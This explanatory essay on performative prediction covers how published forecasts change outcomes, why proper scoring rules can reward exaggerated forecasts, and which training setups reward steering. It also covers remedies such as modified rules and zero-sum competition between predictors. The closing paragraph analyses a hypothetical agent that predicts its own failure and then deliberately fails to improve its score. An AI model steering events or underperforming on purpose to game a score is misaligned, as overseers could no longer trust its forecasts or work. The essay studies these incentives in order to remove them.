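A forecast can also change the event it predicts because people respond to the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that forecasts can also be self-defeating. A warning of heavy traffic, for instance, could keep drivers at home and leave the road clear.

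Suppose that publishing a forecast $p$ changes an event's probability to $f(p)=0.2+0.6p$. A forecast of 0.7 then makes the probability only 0.62. The only self-consistent forecast, or fixed point, is 0.5, the solution to $p=0.2+0.6p$. A forecaster can approach it by repeatedly replacing the forecast with the probability it produced. Starting from 0.2, the next forecasts are 0.32, 0.39 and 0.44, and they continue towards 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model in this way converges under certain conditions, including that its predictions don't affect the world too strongly. If $f(p)=1-p$, for instance, forecasts that start at 0.8 alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 without converging.

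Bodily movement is an extreme case of a self-fulfilling forecast. If reflexes can make almost any prediction about an arm come true, $f(p)$ is close to $p$ and nearly every prediction is self-consistent. An agent then can't use accuracy to choose between raising the arm and keeping it down, so it needs something like a preference.

People who pay for forecasts often use a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. One example is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on these rules assumes the forecast doesn't affect the event. The table shows the expected log score when the forecast does affect the event, with $f(p)=0.2+0.6p$.

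| Forecast | Resulting probability | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.679 |
| 0.84 | 0.70 | −0.665 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | −0.729 |

The accurate forecast of 0.5 scores worse than an exaggerated forecast of 0.84. Exaggerating costs some accuracy, but it makes the event more predictable, and up to a point that is worth more. (A forecast of 0.16 would score equally well by making the event less likely.)

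Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for any strictly proper rule, there is a case in which the best-scoring forecast isn't self-consistent. If the rule is smooth, then under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent.

Some self-consistent forecasts also have better expected scores than others. If 0.05 and 0.7 are both self-consistent, their expected log scores are about −0.20 and −0.61, so a forecaster who had to choose between them would prefer 0.05. That choice would make the event unlikely, which might be welcome if the event is a bank run but not if it is the bank's rescue. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, the self-consistent probabilities of a bank run are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The expected log score is about −0.33 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so it gives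 the forecaster no reason to prefer 0.1, where the bank probably survives, over 0.9.

### Which training rewards steering

Whether a forecaster learns to steer events depends on which effects of its forecast the training takes into account. For the expected log score $S$, the slope has two parts:

$$\frac{dS}{dp}=\underbrace{\frac{f(p)}{p}-\frac{1-f(p)}{1-p}}_{\text{accuracy}}+\underbrace{f'(p)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}_{\text{steering}}.$$

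The accuracy part moves the forecast towards the probability it produced. The steering part rewards the forecaster for making a likely event more likely. At a forecast of 0.7 in the earlier example, the accuracy part is −0.38 and the steering part is +0.51. Training that uses only the accuracy part lowers the forecast until it reaches 0.5, while training that uses both parts raises it towards 0.84.

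During pretraining, a language model maximises the log score on existing text, which its predictions can't change, so pretraining doesn't reward steering. Retraining a forecaster on the results of its earlier forecasts doesn't reward steering either, if each update treats those results as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this kind lead to self-consistent forecasts without favouring any particular one. In the bank example, retraining from a forecast of 0.5 leads to 0.1, and retraining from 0.7 leads to 0.9. Prediction markets also end up close to self-consistent forecasts if each trader has little influence on the price.

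Reinforcement learning can reward a model for steering outcomes. If a model publishes different forecasts and training reinforces those that score best after people have responded, the model learns from each forecast's full effect, including its influence on the outcome. A developer who tests several forecasters in public and keeps the one with the best record also rewards steering, even if none of the forecasters learned to steer deliberately.

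This weakens the prediction that reducing prediction error will by itself give models a drive to change the world. If each new model trains on text that the previous one influenced, the series might drift towards self-fulfilling predictions. But if every update treats the text as fixed, none rewards a model for pushing events in that direction. Continuous learning would create the drive only if the updates also rewarded a model for its influence on later text.

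### Taking away the incentive

One remedy is to change the scoring rule. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that doesn't reward manipulation in a particular model of yes-or-no forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if the influence of a yes-or-no forecast is limited, some scoring rule brings the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistent as desired.

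The rule penalizes inaccuracy heavily relative to the gain from steering, but this requires stakes that grow exponentially. Oesterheld and colleagues say a human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. Even then, the rule most rewards either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. This limits the remedy for a language model, which has to spread probability over thousands of tokens.

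*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes making predictors compete instead. A decision maker asks two or more predictors what would happen after each possible action, then chooses the action with the best predicted result. A single predictor might misreport so that the decision maker picks the action whose result is easiest to predict. Hudson scores the predictors against each other, so that one gains exactly what the other loses. If both make the same forecast, both get zero whichever action the decision maker takes. Neither then benefits from steering the decision maker towards a more predictable result, and Hudson proves that only zero-sum competition makes this possible.

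The same idea seems to help in the earlier example if the public responds to the average of two forecasts. Suppose one forecaster says 0.5 and the other exaggerates and says 0.84. The average is 0.67, which makes the event's probability about 0.60. The forecaster who exaggerated can expect to lose by 0.14, although the same exaggeration would have helped them if they had no rival.

Hudson also tested competition on small models in a toy environment. Under competition, the models didn't learn to steer even when the environment gave them an incentive to. Competition also removed steering from models that had already learned it, faster and more completely than removing the original incentive did. The experiment doesn't show whether large language models would learn to steer in practice.

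Competition would probably help less with an agent that can influence the event in other ways. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of finishing a task if it tries, and must forecast whether it will. If it tries and forecasts 60%, its expected log score is −0.67. If it predicts failure with 99% confidence and then deliberately fails, it scores −0.01. It would also beat a rival that gave it a 60% chance of success, because the rival couldn't know that it planned to fail. A separate reward for finishing the task could outweigh this advantage. If there were no rival, the reward would have to exceed about 1.1 on the same scale.
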